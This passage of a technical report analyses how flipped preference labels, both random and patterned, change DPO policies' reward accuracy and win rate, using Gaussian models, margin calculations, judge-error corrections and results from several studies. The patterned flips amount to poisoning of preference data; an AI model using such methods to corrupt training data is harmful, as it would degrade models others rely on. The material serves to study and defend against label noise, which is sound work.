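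The steep fall in accuracy is easier to account for. Suppose a policy learns the flipping pattern perfectly, so that it reverses its ordering on test comparisons of the affected kinds. If its accuracy would otherwise be A₀, and the affected comparisons are a share ε of the test set and no harder or easier than the rest, its accuracy becomes

A(ε) = (1 − ε)A₀ + ε(1 − A₀) = A₀ − ε(2A₀ − 1)

This table compares that prediction with what Xu and colleagues measured for plain DPO.

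| Flip rate | UltraFeedback, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured | HH Golden, predicted | HH Golden, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.6 | 61.8 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| 20% | 60.9 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 83.5 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| 40% | 53.6 | 51.9 | 59.8 | 58.6 |

Every measured value is within five points of the prediction, so the policies probably learned most of the pattern along with the preferences. Random flips have no pattern to learn. For the two-pass policies of Luo and colleagues, the same formula predicts 56.7% accuracy at 30% flips, but the measured accuracy was 65.3%. The kind of flip therefore explains much of why accuracy barely moved in one study and fell steeply in the other.

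Xu and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge, but only with 20% and 40% of labels flipped. Amplification can't be calculated without a clean-label run. When the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.9 points of accuracy and 6.8 of win rate, while Mistral-7B lost 9.3 and 10.4. With 1,000 prompts per test, these results don't show that accuracy and win rate fell by different amounts in either model.

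### An earlier test on Anthropic's dialogues

Random flips can lower accuracy too. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 dialogues, and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. Plain DPO's accuracy was 63.6% with no injected flips, 62.3% with 10% of labels flipped, 61.3% with 20%, 58.5% with 30% and 55.2% with 40%.

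Wu and colleagues measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare the policy's responses in single-turn dialogues with the responses that the dataset marks as preferred. They report it only for 0% and 40% flips, where plain DPO scored 54.4% and 49.0%. (Their text once gives 56.7% for plain DPO at 0% flips, but both of their tables list that number for Dr. DPO, the method they propose.) From 0% to 40% flips, plain DPO lost 8.4 points of accuracy and 5.4 points of win rate. They report no error margins, and the three-point difference between these losses could be due to chance. The results do not support amplification at 40% flips, and they leave the question open at lower rates.

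One likely reason for the larger fall in accuracy is that more of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong to begin with. Flipping a share b of the labels at random multiplies the excess of correct labels over wrong ones by 1 − 2b. If 23% of UltraFeedback's original labels are wrong, in line with Cho and colleagues' disagreement rate, the excess is 54 percentage points, and 30% flips reduce it to about 22. Pan and colleagues' estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong gives an excess of 22 points before any flips and about 4 after 40% flips. When the excess is that small, a model trained on even a large dataset will learn the wrong ordering of many comparisons. The studies also differ in model and training, so this can only be part of the explanation.

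### The losses side by side

Each cell in this table gives the points of accuracy and then the points of win rate that plain DPO lost relative to the run with no injected flips. A minus sign means a gain, and a dash means the researchers did not report the figure.

| Study and data | Kind of flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback, two passes | random | 1.2 / 4.1 | 1.9 / 8.3 | 1.4 / 15.5 | – |
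| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback, one pass | random | −0.8 / 4.2 | −1.0 / 7.7 | −1.2 / 11.4 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | patterned | 6.5 / 6.9 | 9.6 / 10.7 | 12.8 / 2.3 | 16.4 / 2.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, HH Golden | patterned | 5.4 / 53.0 | 15.4 / 57.1 | 25.6 / 66.0 | 40.3 / 60.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | random | 1.4 / – | 2.4 / – | 5.1 / – | 8.4 / 5.4 |

With 10% of labels flipped, win rate fell further than accuracy in all four rows that have both figures, though the difference in one row is negligible. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell further in two of three rows. It is therefore reasonable to expect win rate to fall more than accuracy at modest flip rates, but not near 40%, where accuracy is often close to chance.

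The sizes of the losses can't be compared across studies because each study used a different opponent. The accuracy tests also differ. For UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues removed test comparisons whose two responses had similar scores, leaving the easier ones.

All the policies in the table are small, with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, and each row relies on a single judge, so it is unknown whether the gap would remain with another. The only results that show amplification under random flips come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one dataset and one reward model acting as judge. They are consistent across flip rates and training lengths, but they need repeating in other setups before anyone treats the size of the gap as typical.

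### When only the strength of a preference is noisy

A different kind of noise separates the two measures more directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train policies on judgments about pairs of comparisons. Given that A beats B and C beats D, a labeler decides which of the two preferences is stronger. Their method, DPO-PoP, then trains the policy to give the stronger comparison the larger reward margin, using the loss

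−log σ( m_strong − m_weak )

where m is the reward margin. Training adjusts only m_strong and treats m_weak as a fixed target, limited to values between 0 and 10. One version, DPO-PoP-random, pairs comparisons at random, so strong preferences more often serve as the example to learn from. The other, DPO-PoP-iter, matches every comparison with the same number of weaker ones and so gives them all equal weight.

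Accuracy and win rate diverge in this experiment even before any label noise is added. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six seeds and took the strength of each preference from the dataset's scores. They used the reward model UltraRM to judge each policy against plain DPO. The correlation in this table is between the policy's reward margins and the dataset's score differences.

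| Method | Accuracy | Correlation (Pearson) | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 0.29 | – |
| DPO with a required margin of 1 | 71.2 | 0.29 | 54.9 |
| DPO with a required margin equal to the score difference | 71.9 | 0.34 | 61.3 |
| DPO with the loss weighted by the score difference | 72.1 | 0.34 | 53.7 |
| DPO-PoP-iter | 80.0 | 0.24 | 57.8 |
| DPO-PoP-random | 71.1 | 0.36 | 62.4 |

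DPO-PoP-random had the highest win rate and the lowest accuracy in the table. DPO-PoP-iter was nearly nine points more accurate but won less often. Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO-PoP-iter orders more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones, and they suspect that this makes its writing worse. Correlation doesn't reliably predict win rate either. Two methods have a correlation of 0.34, but their win rates differ by more than seven points. The win rates also depend on the judge, since UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts.

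Changing the amount of training data even moved accuracy and win rate in opposite directions. With a smaller set of 7,500 comparisons, matching each comparison with four weaker ones instead of one lowered DPO-PoP-iter's accuracy from 67% to 65% but raised its win rate from 55% to 77%.

To test the effect of noise, Chittepu and colleagues reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength labels at random. Reversing a label corrupts information about how much better one response is than another, but doesn't change which response is preferred. As noise increased, the correlations and win rates fell for both versions. Accuracy fell marginally for DPO-PoP-random and rose slightly for DPO-PoP-iter. The researchers present these results in charts and do not tabulate the losses. They also trained no plain DPO policy on noisy labels, because plain DPO does not use strength labels. The table of losses therefore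 omits this experiment.

The result fits the idea that a policy's writing depends on the size of its reward margins and not only on their sign. A second test by the same researchers weakens that reading. In it, a strength label was correct with probability

σ( (m_strong − m_weak) / τ )

where m now stands for the true strength of each preference, and a higher temperature τ makes mistakes more common, above all between preferences of similar strength. Raising τ from 1 to 16 left DPO-PoP-iter's win rate at 56% and lifted DPO-PoP-random's from 56% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% for the first and from 67.2% to 69.5% for the second.

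Chittepu and colleagues take this as evidence that their method tolerates realistic noise. But at τ = 16, two preferences whose strengths differ by 2 get the correct label only 53% of the time. Unless most differences in strength were far larger than that, many of the labels were nearly random, and win rate should have fallen as it did in the first test. The second test has no noise-free run of its own, but DPO-PoP-random had a win rate of 62.4% without noise in the main results, so noise may already have lowered win rate at the lowest temperature.

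## How much of the gap comes from the yardsticks themselves?

When flipped labels lower a policy's win rate by four points and reward accuracy by one, the gap may come entirely from the metrics, not from anything that goes wrong between the reward and the finished policy. Both metrics are percentages, but of different things, so the same decline in quality need not take the same number of points off each, just as the same drop in temperature is more degrees in Fahrenheit than in Celsius.

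This explanation accounts for much of the evidence. A model in which noise does only one kind of damage can reproduce the gaps Luo and colleagues measured with 10% and 20% of labels flipped. It fits their 30% result poorly, and it cannot produce a rise in accuracy together with a fall in win rate.

### A Gaussian model

This calculation is original to this report. Suppose every response has a true reward, which is the quality a perfect judge would assign it, and a learned reward, which approximates the true one. Among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, both rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The only effect of label noise is to lower ρ.

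To find the accuracy, draw two responses from the reference policy. The difference in their true rewards and the difference in their learned rewards also have correlation ρ. The two differences have the same sign, so that the learned reward ranks the pair correctly, with probability

A = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Training then "tilts" the policy, weighting it by exp(t × learned reward). The tilted policy solves the KL-penalized objective, with t in place of 1/β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this solution is unique, so no other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher average learned reward.

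The tilt raises the average learned reward from 0 to t and the average true reward from 0 to ρt. It leaves the spread of both unchanged and moves the policy t²/2 nats from the reference policy. The true reward of a tuned response minus that of a reference response is therefore normal, with mean ρt and variance 2. The win rate against the reference policy is

W = Φ( ρt / √2 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Between two tuned policies with correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ and the same t, the first wins with probability

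W = Φ( (ρ₁ − ρ₂)t / √2 )

If noise lowers ρ from 0.9 to 0.8, accuracy falls 6.1 points, from 85.6% to 79.5%. The drop in win rate depends on the opponent and on how far training moves the policy.

| Distance from the reference policy | t | Win rate against the reference policy | Loss | Win rate against the clean-label policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1 | 73.8 → 71.4 | 2.4 | 50.0 → 47.2 | 2.8 |
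| 2 nats | 2 | 89.8 → 87.1 | 2.7 | 50.0 → 44.4 | 5.6 |
| 8 nats | 4 | 99.5 → 98.8 | 0.6 | 50.0 → 38.9 | 11.1 |
| 50 nats | 10 | 100 → 100 | 0.0 | 50.0 → 24.0 | 26.0 |

The damage to the reward is identical in every row, yet the loss of win rate ranges from nothing to 26 points. Against the clean-label policy, it overtakes the loss of accuracy at about 2.4 nats. For a small decline in ρ, the ratio of win rate lost to accuracy lost is

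(√π / 2) · t · √(1 − ρ²)

which grows with t and is larger for a less accurate reward. Amplification in this model is a property of the two formulas. It requires no interaction between noise and training.

Wen, Lou and colleagues used nearly the same model in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They wrote the learned reward as the true reward, with variance σ_r², plus independent normal noise, with variance σ². The share of any gain in learned reward that is also a gain in true reward is then σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²), which equals ρ². They computed accuracy by numerical integration, but their integral has a closed form, the arcsine expression above.

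They tested the relationship on ten reward models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different shares of flipped labels. Each model served in turn as the true standard for the other nine. Accuracy and policy performance rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several sampled responses and 0.61 when it was tuned with reinforcement learning. But some results for best-of-several sampling were far from the predicted curve, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The Gaussian model therefore describes a tendency that individual reward models can depart from.

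### The opponent sets the slope

In this model, an opponent affects a policy's win rate only through its average quality. The win rate is most sensitive to changes in the policy's average true reward when the policy and opponent are evenly matched. At a 50% win rate, a decline of a tenth of a standard deviation in average true reward lowers the win rate by 2.8 points. The same decline lowers it by 1.3 points at 90% and by 0.2 points at 99%.

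The reference policy is therefore a poor opponent for detecting damage to a well-tuned policy, which can lose quality and still win most of its contests. In the model, a small decline in ρ can reduce win rate against the reference policy more than it reduces accuracy only if ρ is below about 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. Above that level, accuracy always falls more, however far training moves the policy. This insensitivity may also partly explain why the curve that Gao and colleagues measured against the reference policy was shallow at low noise and steep near 50%.

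Evaluations of finished models show the same saturation. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues used each of 22 models as the fixed opponent for the others on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every rival on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not show which rival was better. Rankings based on comparisons with o3 had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairings. The correlation was 0.96 when the opponent was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. Very weak opponents also gave less reliable rankings.

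Saturation also raises the number of prompts an experiment needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the common opponent differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting this would take about 1,010 prompts with o3 Mini, the most informative opponent, and 1,370 with o3. They recommend comparing models directly when there are only two or three of them, or when one is a natural baseline, as the clean-label policy is for a policy trained on flipped labels.

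The model assumes that a single scale of quality determines every comparison. Real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When they do, a drop in win rate against one opponent doesn't convert exactly into a drop against another.

Amplification doesn't always occur in direct contests between tuned policies, either. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues had nine existing reward models choose preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

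The most accurate of the nine reward models agreed with human votes on 66.6% of hard prompts, and the least accurate on 56.6%. The policies trained on their choices scored 1216 and 1173. A 43-point lead on the Arena's rating scale corresponds to winning about 56% of contests, so a ten-point difference in accuracy came with a win rate about six points above even. The Gaussian model gives that ratio if training moves the policies by less than one nat. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figures come from responses by 20 other models, and the reward models differed in much more than label noise.

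### Wrong labels in the accuracy test

Accuracy also has a fault of its own. Experimenters leave injected flips out of the test set but usually can't remove the natural errors. If a share a of the test labels is wrong, and these errors are independent of the policy's errors, a policy with true accuracy A agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

A_measured = (1 − a)A + a(1 − A) = a + (1 − 2a)A

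Each point of true accuracy lost therefore shows up as a loss of only 1 − 2a points.

Cho and colleagues report that an independent reward model disagreed with the label on 22.9% of held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, which is a possible value of a. If every disagreement marks a wrong label, 1 − 2a is 0.54. A perfect policy would then score 77.1%, and any measured loss would be just over half the true loss.

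That value of a is uncertain because the reward model makes mistakes too. If it were wrong on 10% of comparisons, independently of the labels, only about 16% of the labels would need to be wrong to produce the same disagreement, and the measured loss would be 68% of the true loss. If the reward model and the labels share errors, such as a bias toward long answers, the share of wrong labels could exceed 22.9%.

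Dividing by 0.54 turns the accuracy losses of Luo and colleagues after two passes into larger ones:

| Flip rate | Accuracy lost, as measured | Accuracy lost, corrected | Win rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 15.5 |

Correcting for wrong test labels nearly halves the ratio of win-rate loss to reward-accuracy loss, but win rate still falls more than reward accuracy at every flip rate. Wrong test labels can therefore make the amplification look larger here without being its only source.

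The independence assumption may well fail. People and models both make more mistakes on close pairs, and a policy trained on UltraFeedback can learn the same systematic errors that its test labels contain, so repeating them counts as correct. Then a single factor of 1 − 2a no longer describes the effect of the label errors, and the correction could be too large or too small.

### Noisy judges do the same to win rate

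A judge's mistakes compress win rate in the same way. Let θ be the true win rate, q₁ the probability that the judge recognizes a true win, and q₀ the probability that it recognizes a true loss. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the win rate that such a judge reports, on average, as

W_measured = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

A true drop of one point then appears as a drop of q₁ + q₀ − 1 points. If the judge misreads wins and losses with the same probability b, the factor is 1 − 2b, the same as for wrong test labels.

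*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with human labels. In one case the judge recognized 81% of wins and 50% of losses, and in another, 64% and 50%. Those error rates would compress a true difference to 31% and 14% of its size, respectively. The 11-point loss in the Gaussian example would then appear as about 3.4 or 1.5 points, which is less than the loss of accuracy, so the results would not show the amplification.

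Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they have some human verdicts to compare with. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction with a confidence interval, but correcting makes the estimate less precise. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a correction that simply inverts the formula gave intervals too wide to be useful, and the better methods still gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average. With intervals that wide, researchers cannot tell whether flips lower a policy's win rate by 4 points or 15.

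Changing the judge also changed the size of the differences in the PLC-DPO experiments. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, the 7-billion-parameter PLC-DPO policy had a win rate of 76.9% against plain DPO when Skywork-Reward-V2 was the judge, but 61.3% when Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6. ROPO's win rate was 71.9% with Skywork and 55.0% with Claude. Switching to Claude therefore cut PLC-DPO's margin above 50% from 27 points to 11, and ROPO's from 22 to 5. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion, but a study's choice of judge could clearly change how large its amplification looks.

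If the test labels have error rate a and the judge has error rate b, the measured ratio of losses is the true ratio multiplied by (1 − 2b) / (1 − 2a). The two errors cancel when their rates are equal, and the measured ratio exceeds the true one only if the test labels are less reliable than the judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 is unlikely to be a perfect judge, so the true win-rate losses are probably larger than those in the table above.

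### Where different units are not enough

The Gaussian model has few enough parameters to be checked against the results of Luo and colleagues. Each corrected accuracy gives a value of ρ, which together with the measured win rate gives a distance from the reference policy. This calculation assumes a perfect judge.

| Flip rate | Corrected accuracy | ρ | Win rate | Distance the model requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
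| 0% | 80.8 | 0.82 | 50.0 | – |
| 10% | 78.6 | 0.78 | 45.9 | 6 nats |
| 20% | 77.3 | 0.76 | 41.7 | 10 nats |
| 30% | 78.2 | 0.78 | 34.5 | 67 nats |

Given the errors in the accuracy figures, six and ten nats are close enough that one setting could explain both results. The 30% result does not fit, because the model would require about 35 nats even if the true accuracy loss there were two standard errors larger than measured. All these policies faced the same clean-label opponents, whose distance from the reference policy cannot depend on the challenger's flip rate.

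The results for policies trained for one pass are harder to explain this way. Between 0% and 30% flips, their accuracy rose by 1.2 points while their win rate fell by 11.4. In the model, both measures rise with ρ when t is fixed, so a change in ρ cannot move them in opposite directions. Damping from wrong test labels can't explain the rise in accuracy either. The factor 1 − 2a is positive as long as fewer than half the test labels are wrong, so a true fall in accuracy would still appear as a fall. At most, the yardsticks could make a small fall in accuracy look like no change.

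The Gaussian model can fail completely when label flips follow a pattern. At 10% flips on HH Golden, plain DPO lost 5.4 points of accuracy, for which the model predicts a drop of about half a point in win rate against the reference policy. Xu and colleagues measured a drop of 53 points, which left the win rate well below 50%. Under the model, a win rate below 50% is possible only if the policy's learned reward ranks most pairs wrongly, but this policy's reward ranked nearly all of them correctly.

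One assumption behind these failures is that the learned reward correlates with the true reward equally well among the reference policy's responses and among the better responses that the tuned policy writes. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and shows that the divergence between a policy tuned on the true reward and one tuned on the learned reward depends on how much the reward error varies among the responses of policies in between the two. A learned reward can rank ordinary responses well and still misjudge the unusual ones that training makes common, and accuracy on ordinary pairs would not reveal this.

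Results from Wen and colleagues support this concern. For policies tuned by reinforcement learning, reward accuracy predicted policy quality best when the test compared high-ranked responses with middling ones. For best-of-n sampling, which changes the policy less, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. In both cases, the useful test pairs were in the quality range where the optimization method operated.

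The value of t²/2 nats also assumes a normal distribution. For other distributions it holds only for small tilts, as *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows. At 50 nats, the figures in the first table illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts for a real language model.

More accurate reward models don't always produce stronger policies, as they would if reward accuracy and policy performance differed only in their units. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), language models trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with the most accurate ones on tasks that scored relevance, factuality and completeness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which greater accuracy did not reliably produce a stronger policy.

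The Arena experiment also contains such a reversal. One of the Skywork reward models was 3.3 points more accurate on hard prompts than a model called OffsetBias, but the policy trained on its choices scored 24 rating points lower than the one trained on OffsetBias's. Even so, Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences predicted the final scores better than any other measure they tried on the same data. Accuracy is therefore informative about the policy, but a given gain in accuracy does not correspond to a fixed gain in win rate.

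The remaining assumption is that every policy moves the same distance from the reference policy. DPO does not enforce this, and dropping it changes the fit considerably. If two policies have their own values of t, the first wins with probability

W = Φ( (ρ₁t₁ − ρ₂t₂) / √2 )

Suppose the clean-label policy moved 8 nats. After two passes, the policy trained with 30% flips would have to move about 6 nats to lose 15.5 points of win rate, and neither policy would need to move 67. After one pass, moving about 5 nats instead of 8 would produce the 11.4-point loss even though accuracy rose.

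## How can flips weaken a policy that still ranks responses correctly?

Random flips make each preference look weaker than it is. With enough data, a DPO policy can still rank two responses in the right order, but it fits a smaller reward margin and so moves less from the reference policy. If moving further would have improved its writing, the policy wins less often. Preference accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it depends only on which response ranks higher, not on the size of the margin. Smaller margins would also explain why policies trained on flipped labels might stop at the shorter distances required for the Gaussian model to fit the results of Luo and colleagues.

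### How random flips shrink the margin

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and an experimenter flips each label with probability ε. The label then favors A with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below 50%, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so a model that learns q exactly ranks the two responses as it would have without flips. The DPO loss is smallest when σ(margin) equals q, so the fitted margin is the log-odds of q, log( q / (1 − q) ).

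| Share who prefer A | Margin with no flips | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Flipping 5% of the labels removes about 10% of the margin on a 60% preference but 40% of the margin on a 99% preference. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, even a unanimous preference appears reversed in that share, so no fitted margin can exceed log((1 − ε) / ε). That limit is 2.94 at 5% flips and 1.39 at 20%. Random errors already in the data impose the same kind of limit. In a dataset with 20% natural noise, flipping a random 10% of the labels raises total noise to 26% and lowers the limit from 1.39 to 1.05.

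The definition of the implicit reward connects the margin m to the policy's behavior:

π(A) / π(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) · exp( m / β )

With β = 0.1, a 90% preference moves the log of this ratio by 22 nats without flips and by 10.5 nats with 20% flips. For close preferences, flips at rate ε multiply the margin by nearly 1 − 2ε, which is the same as dividing β by 1 − 2ε, so training with β = 0.1 on labels with 10% flips is like training with β = 0.125 on clean ones.

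In the Gaussian model, flips that shrink the learned reward can lower win rate without reducing accuracy. Multiplying every learned reward by a positive constant c leaves the ranking unchanged, but it multiplies the tilt t by c and the distance from the reference policy by c². Take a clean-label policy at 2 nats whose learned reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one. If flips shrink the learned reward to 80% of its size, the policy stops at 1.3 nats and wins 41% of its contests with the clean-label policy, nine points below an even split, even though reward accuracy is the same. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured.

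### How flips reduce the value of the data

The ranking is sure to survive random flips only with unlimited data. In a finite dataset, flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the average signal per label by 1 − 2ε but leaves the scatter of individual labels about the same. Averaging n labels divides the scatter by √n, so the ratio of signal to scatter is proportional to (1 − 2ε)√n, the same as for n(1 − 2ε)² clean labels.

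| Flip rate | Worth of n comparisons | Comparisons needed to match n clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81n | 1.2n |
| 10% | 0.64n | 1.6n |
| 20% | 0.36n | 2.8n |
| 30% | 0.16n | 6.3n |
| 40% | 0.04n | 25n |

By this measure, the 19,852 comparisons that Luo and colleagues used are worth about 12,700 clean ones at 10% flips and 3,200 at 30%. The formula is most accurate for close preferences. When a preference is clear, clean labels vary little, so flips add proportionally more variation. For estimating the strength of a 90% preference, 5% flips reduce the value of the labels to 61%, not the 81% the formula gives. But it takes few labels to tell which response is preferred in such a case, so the ranking can be correct even when the strength estimate is less accurate.

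The same factor appears in a guarantee for rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate of random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to

( 1 / (1 − 2ε) ) · √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters. To keep the same guarantee, rDPO therefore needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, up to a normalizing constant, and it assumes that the reference policy's responses cover those features well. It limits how bad the shortfall can be and doesn't predict its actual size. It also concerns rDPO, whereas plain DPO trained on flipped labels keeps its shrunken margins however much data it has.

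A second theoretical result, from Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), concerns the share of new comparisons that a policy orders wrongly after a limited number of training steps. The analysis represents prompts as points on a sphere, clustered around one of two directions depending on which of two opposite answers they call for. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate with n training comparisons stays close to zero until the flip rate ε comes within about √(log n / n) of 50%. If they are looser, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors.

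Im and Li found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject a given behavior, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. One behavior was a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and the other was a desire to remove safety precautions. In the model's internal representations, the average statements expressing and rejecting the behavior were 18.3 units apart for acausal trades and 5.1 for removing safety precautions. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for acausal trades before declining steadily. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated fewer.

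Accuracy can therefore stay nearly flat over a range of flip rates even as the margins shrink. But the theory describes choices between two single-token answers and applies only while the loss is still close to its starting value. It doesn't cover longer training, when a policy may begin to memorize individual wrong labels.

### Errors of scale and errors of direction

Simulations by Luo and colleagues separate the size of the learned reward from its ranking. Each simulated comparison has 10 or 50 features, and its true margin is a weighted sum of them. DPO then reduces to logistic regression, which estimates the weights. If the estimated weights have the wrong scale, all margins are too large or too small. If they have the wrong direction, the features have the wrong relative importance. Only an error in direction changes how the model ranks responses.

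This table shows results for two kinds of label flips, averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%. Some flips were random, while others fell mainly on comparisons with a high value of one feature unrelated to the true preference. The second kind used skewed features. The angle measures the error in direction, and the relative error measures the combined error in direction and scale as a fraction of the true weights.

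| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Relative error, feature-based flips | Angle, feature-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the correct labels | 0.16 | 9° | 0.17 | 9° |
| DPO | 0.63 | 22° | 0.67 | 34° |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 22° | 0.56 | 34° |
| RW-DPO | 0.38 | 22° | 0.53 | 32° |

Under random flips, both rDPO and RW-DPO, the method Luo and colleagues propose, correct much of the error of scale but almost none of the error of direction, as expected from the argument about margins. With unlimited data and symmetrically distributed features, random flips shrink the weights without changing their direction, so there is no systematic error of direction to correct.

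The remaining 22° comes from having too little data, and its size agrees with the formula for effective sample size. If the angle grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), its average over the four flip rates should be 2.6 times the clean value of 8.6°, or 22.4°. The measured value is 21.9°. Luo and colleagues do not make this comparison.

At 10% flips, the same rule predicts an angle of about 10.7°. With symmetric features, the probability that a model misorders a pair of responses is the angle divided by 180°. Wrong orderings would therefore rise from 4.8% to 6.0%, lowering accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. But DPO's relative error more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.36, which implies margins about two-thirds of their true size.

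Feature-based flips change the direction itself. DPO's angle grows from 16° at 10% flips to 24° at 20%, 37° at 30% and 58° at 40%.

 rDPO's angles are almost identical to DPO's, because a correction for a uniform flip rate has no information about which comparisons have the wrong label. At 40%, none of the methods recovers the true direction. Shrunken margins therefore cannot be the main explanation where flips follow a pattern, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which accuracy fell steeply.

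### Three losses and the push they give the policy

If flips do their damage by shrinking margins, then a loss that restores the margins should restore win rate. rDPO and cDPO are useful tests because they change the margins in opposite ways. Write L for the DPO loss on a comparison as labeled and L′ for the loss on the same comparison with its label reversed. The two methods minimize

cDPO: (1 − ε)L + εL′

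rDPO: ( (1 − ε)L − εL′ ) / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO hedges by giving the reversed label some weight. rDPO subtracts the reversed label's loss, so that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

Each training step raises the probability of the labeled winner relative to the loser. The strength of this push depends on the current margin m in favor of the labeled winner. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it is

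- σ(−m) for DPO,
- σ(−m) − ε for cDPO,
- σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε) for rDPO.

Flipped labels push the policy toward the worse response, which cancels part of the push from correct labels. At the start of training, when m = 0, clean labels give an average push of ½ toward the better response. Averaging the three formulas over random flips gives ½(1 − 2ε) for DPO, ½(1 − 2ε)² for cDPO and ½ for rDPO. At 20% flips, these are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.50, so cDPO weakens the push further and rDPO restores it to its clean-label value.

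An experiment with movie reviews fits this account. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete reviews with positive sentiment, using 10,000 comparisons and a sentiment classifier as the gold reward model. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, DPO with clean labels had an average reward of 0.99. With flipped labels, the average was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. By the formula above, the flipped data were equivalent to only about 400 clean comparisons, so the task must be easy. The three methods ranked in the same order on Anthropic's dialogues, with Llama-2-7B and ε set to 0.1. rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%.

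Luo and colleagues provide a harder test, giving both corrected losses, rDPO and cDPO, the true flip rate. This table shows win rates against the clean-label policies trained for two passes, and the flipped-label columns average the results at 10%, 20% and 30% flips. With no flips, rDPO and cDPO are identical to DPO.

| Method | Win rate, one pass, no flips | Win rate, one pass, flips | Win rate, two passes, no flips | Win rate, two passes, flips | Accuracy, two passes, flips |
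|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 40.7 | 65.2 |
| rDPO | – | 30.4 | – | 45.3 | 64.6 |
| cDPO | – | 29.3 | – | 36.8 | 66.2 |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 39.2 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 62.4 |
| RW-DPO | 48.8 | 39.3 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 63.0 |

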